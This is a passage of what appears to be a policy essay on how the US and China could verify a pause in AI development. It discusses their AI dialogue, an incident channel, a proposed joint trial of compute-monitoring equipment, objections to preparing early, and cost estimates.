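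Bessent has since suggested topics including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest either government has publicly come to verification, because it could bring technical staff from both countries together, but learning how the other side tests its models does not show which models it has.

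For the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, the China specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two sides would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to the job. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

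During a halt, a working channel could help governments rule out innocent explanations of suspicious activity. If American analysts saw a closed Chinese data centre drawing power, they could ask China about it within the hour. They couldn't verify the answer through the channel alone, so it would be useful mainly alongside inspectors who could visit the site.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He mentioned no way to verify this, and it is hard to imagine one, since inspectors would have to watch how the armed forces make decisions.

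Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne mention a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. If it did, neither government has announced anything from it that would help verify a halt. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Interfax-Ukraine reported that at the Shenzhen summit that week, Trump opposed any global regulation and anything that could control or restrain AI. The next day, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI is "super intelligence", his preferred term. Verification research restrains nobody, so it could probably go ahead under such a policy, but a standing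 agreement on inspections looks out of reach for now.

### A joint trial of equipment

IFP proposes that the dialogue cover which verification technologies the two countries would use, and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. A small trial could follow, like the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would run a set of AI jobs on a few servers while the other's team measured them with its own instruments. Some jobs would differ from what the host had declared, and the visitors would have to find them.

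Export controls need not prevent this, because a first trial could use H200s, the chip that Amodo's pilot runs on and that China can already buy under licence. Two servers in each country would probably cost $1–2 million in total, judging by IFP's prices. Getting permission for the visits and agreeing on what each team could take home would be harder.

A successful trial would show that the instruments can detect false declarations on those machines. The two governments would still have to repeat the trial on newer chips, including Chinese ones, before they could rely on the method in a halt.

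### Objections to preparing early

The equipment might be out of date before anyone needs it. If the world's computing power doubles each year and a device fits only the chips that existed when engineers designed it, after two years it will fit only a quarter of the world's computing power. This is a good argument against stockpiling complicated devices, but a weaker one against research. Meters on power lines do not depend much on the chip, and engineers who have built one secure enclosure should be able to design the next one faster. IFP's testbeds would need new hardware regularly, so they would be a continuing expense.

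Governments or companies could also misuse the tools. A register shows a government who owns computing power. A device that can switch off a foreign state's chips could also switch off a domestic critic's, and large AI companies that helped to run AIVEC might write standards that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. One of IFP's five criteria for early action rules out any new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, but its effectiveness depends on the people who apply it. Governments could reduce the danger by preparing devices that report on chips before devices that disable them, and by writing legal limits on the register's use before they start filling it.

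The most influential objection in Washington is that preparation could weaken the country that prepares, by revealing secrets, taking engineers away from other work or suggesting that the government was ready to stop. The direct cost looks small, since the field has only about 50 people and the equipment for early research would cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP also recommends widening the American lead over China, which it estimates at about eight months in model capability and tenfold in computing power. It thinks stricter export controls and better protection against copying could extend the capability lead to more than two years in the best case.

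A longer lead would give the United States more time to respond to cheating, as in Gan's model, but it would also give China less reason to accept a halt that froze it in second place. Chinese officials who suspected a trap in 2024 would find joint work on verification and measures to hold China back in the same list of recommendations. IFP points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear arms while they competed elsewhere. But those two were roughly equal, whereas under IFP's plan the United States would seek an agreement while its lead was growing. This tension between extending the lead and getting China to agree is probably the weakest part of the plan.

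Finally, the crisis may never come. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, and they worry that governments might regulate badly. They still want to prepare, because they expect an unprepared government to do worse. There are already signs of blunt measures. IFP reports that New York has paused permits for new hyperscale data centres and that 14 states are considering moratoriums of their own. It warns that without better verification, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

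By a rough calculation, preparations that let governments reopen the data centres one month earlier would pay for themselves if the chance of a halt that switched off all 22 million H100-equivalents was above about 2 per cent. Three years of CAISI's proposed budget, a $50 million prototyping cluster and both of RAND's secure facilities at their highest estimates would cost about $700 million. If an hour on each H100-equivalent was worth $2 (an assumed rental price), each month of the halt would waste about $32 billion of computing time. The estimate assumes that the preparations work, and leaves out the cost of a verifiable data centre and the value of preventing a catastrophe.

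### What would be useful without a treaty

Several preparations would be worth having even if no government ever agreed to a halt. Officials could use a chip register to find smuggled chips and enforce export controls. With reliable location checks, the United States could sell more chips to friendly countries with less fear that they would end up elsewhere. Better security for model weights would protect companies from theft, and a larger CAISI could help the government understand new models.

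Verification equipment also has civilian uses. AI companies could use it to prove to one another that they were keeping a shared safety rule that would put any company following it alone at a competitive disadvantage. IFP's example is a promise not to train models on certain dangerous virology data. This would give companies a reason to install and improve the equipment in peacetime, so inspectors would have something better than a prototype if a crisis came.

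Access laws for foreign inspectors and a joint trial would bring fewer benefits without an agreement. But they are cheap, and because two governments have to negotiate them, they take time that extra money cannot easily shorten. If the United States and China want to be able to verify a halt within weeks, they would do well to put a joint trial on the agenda of their existing dialogue.
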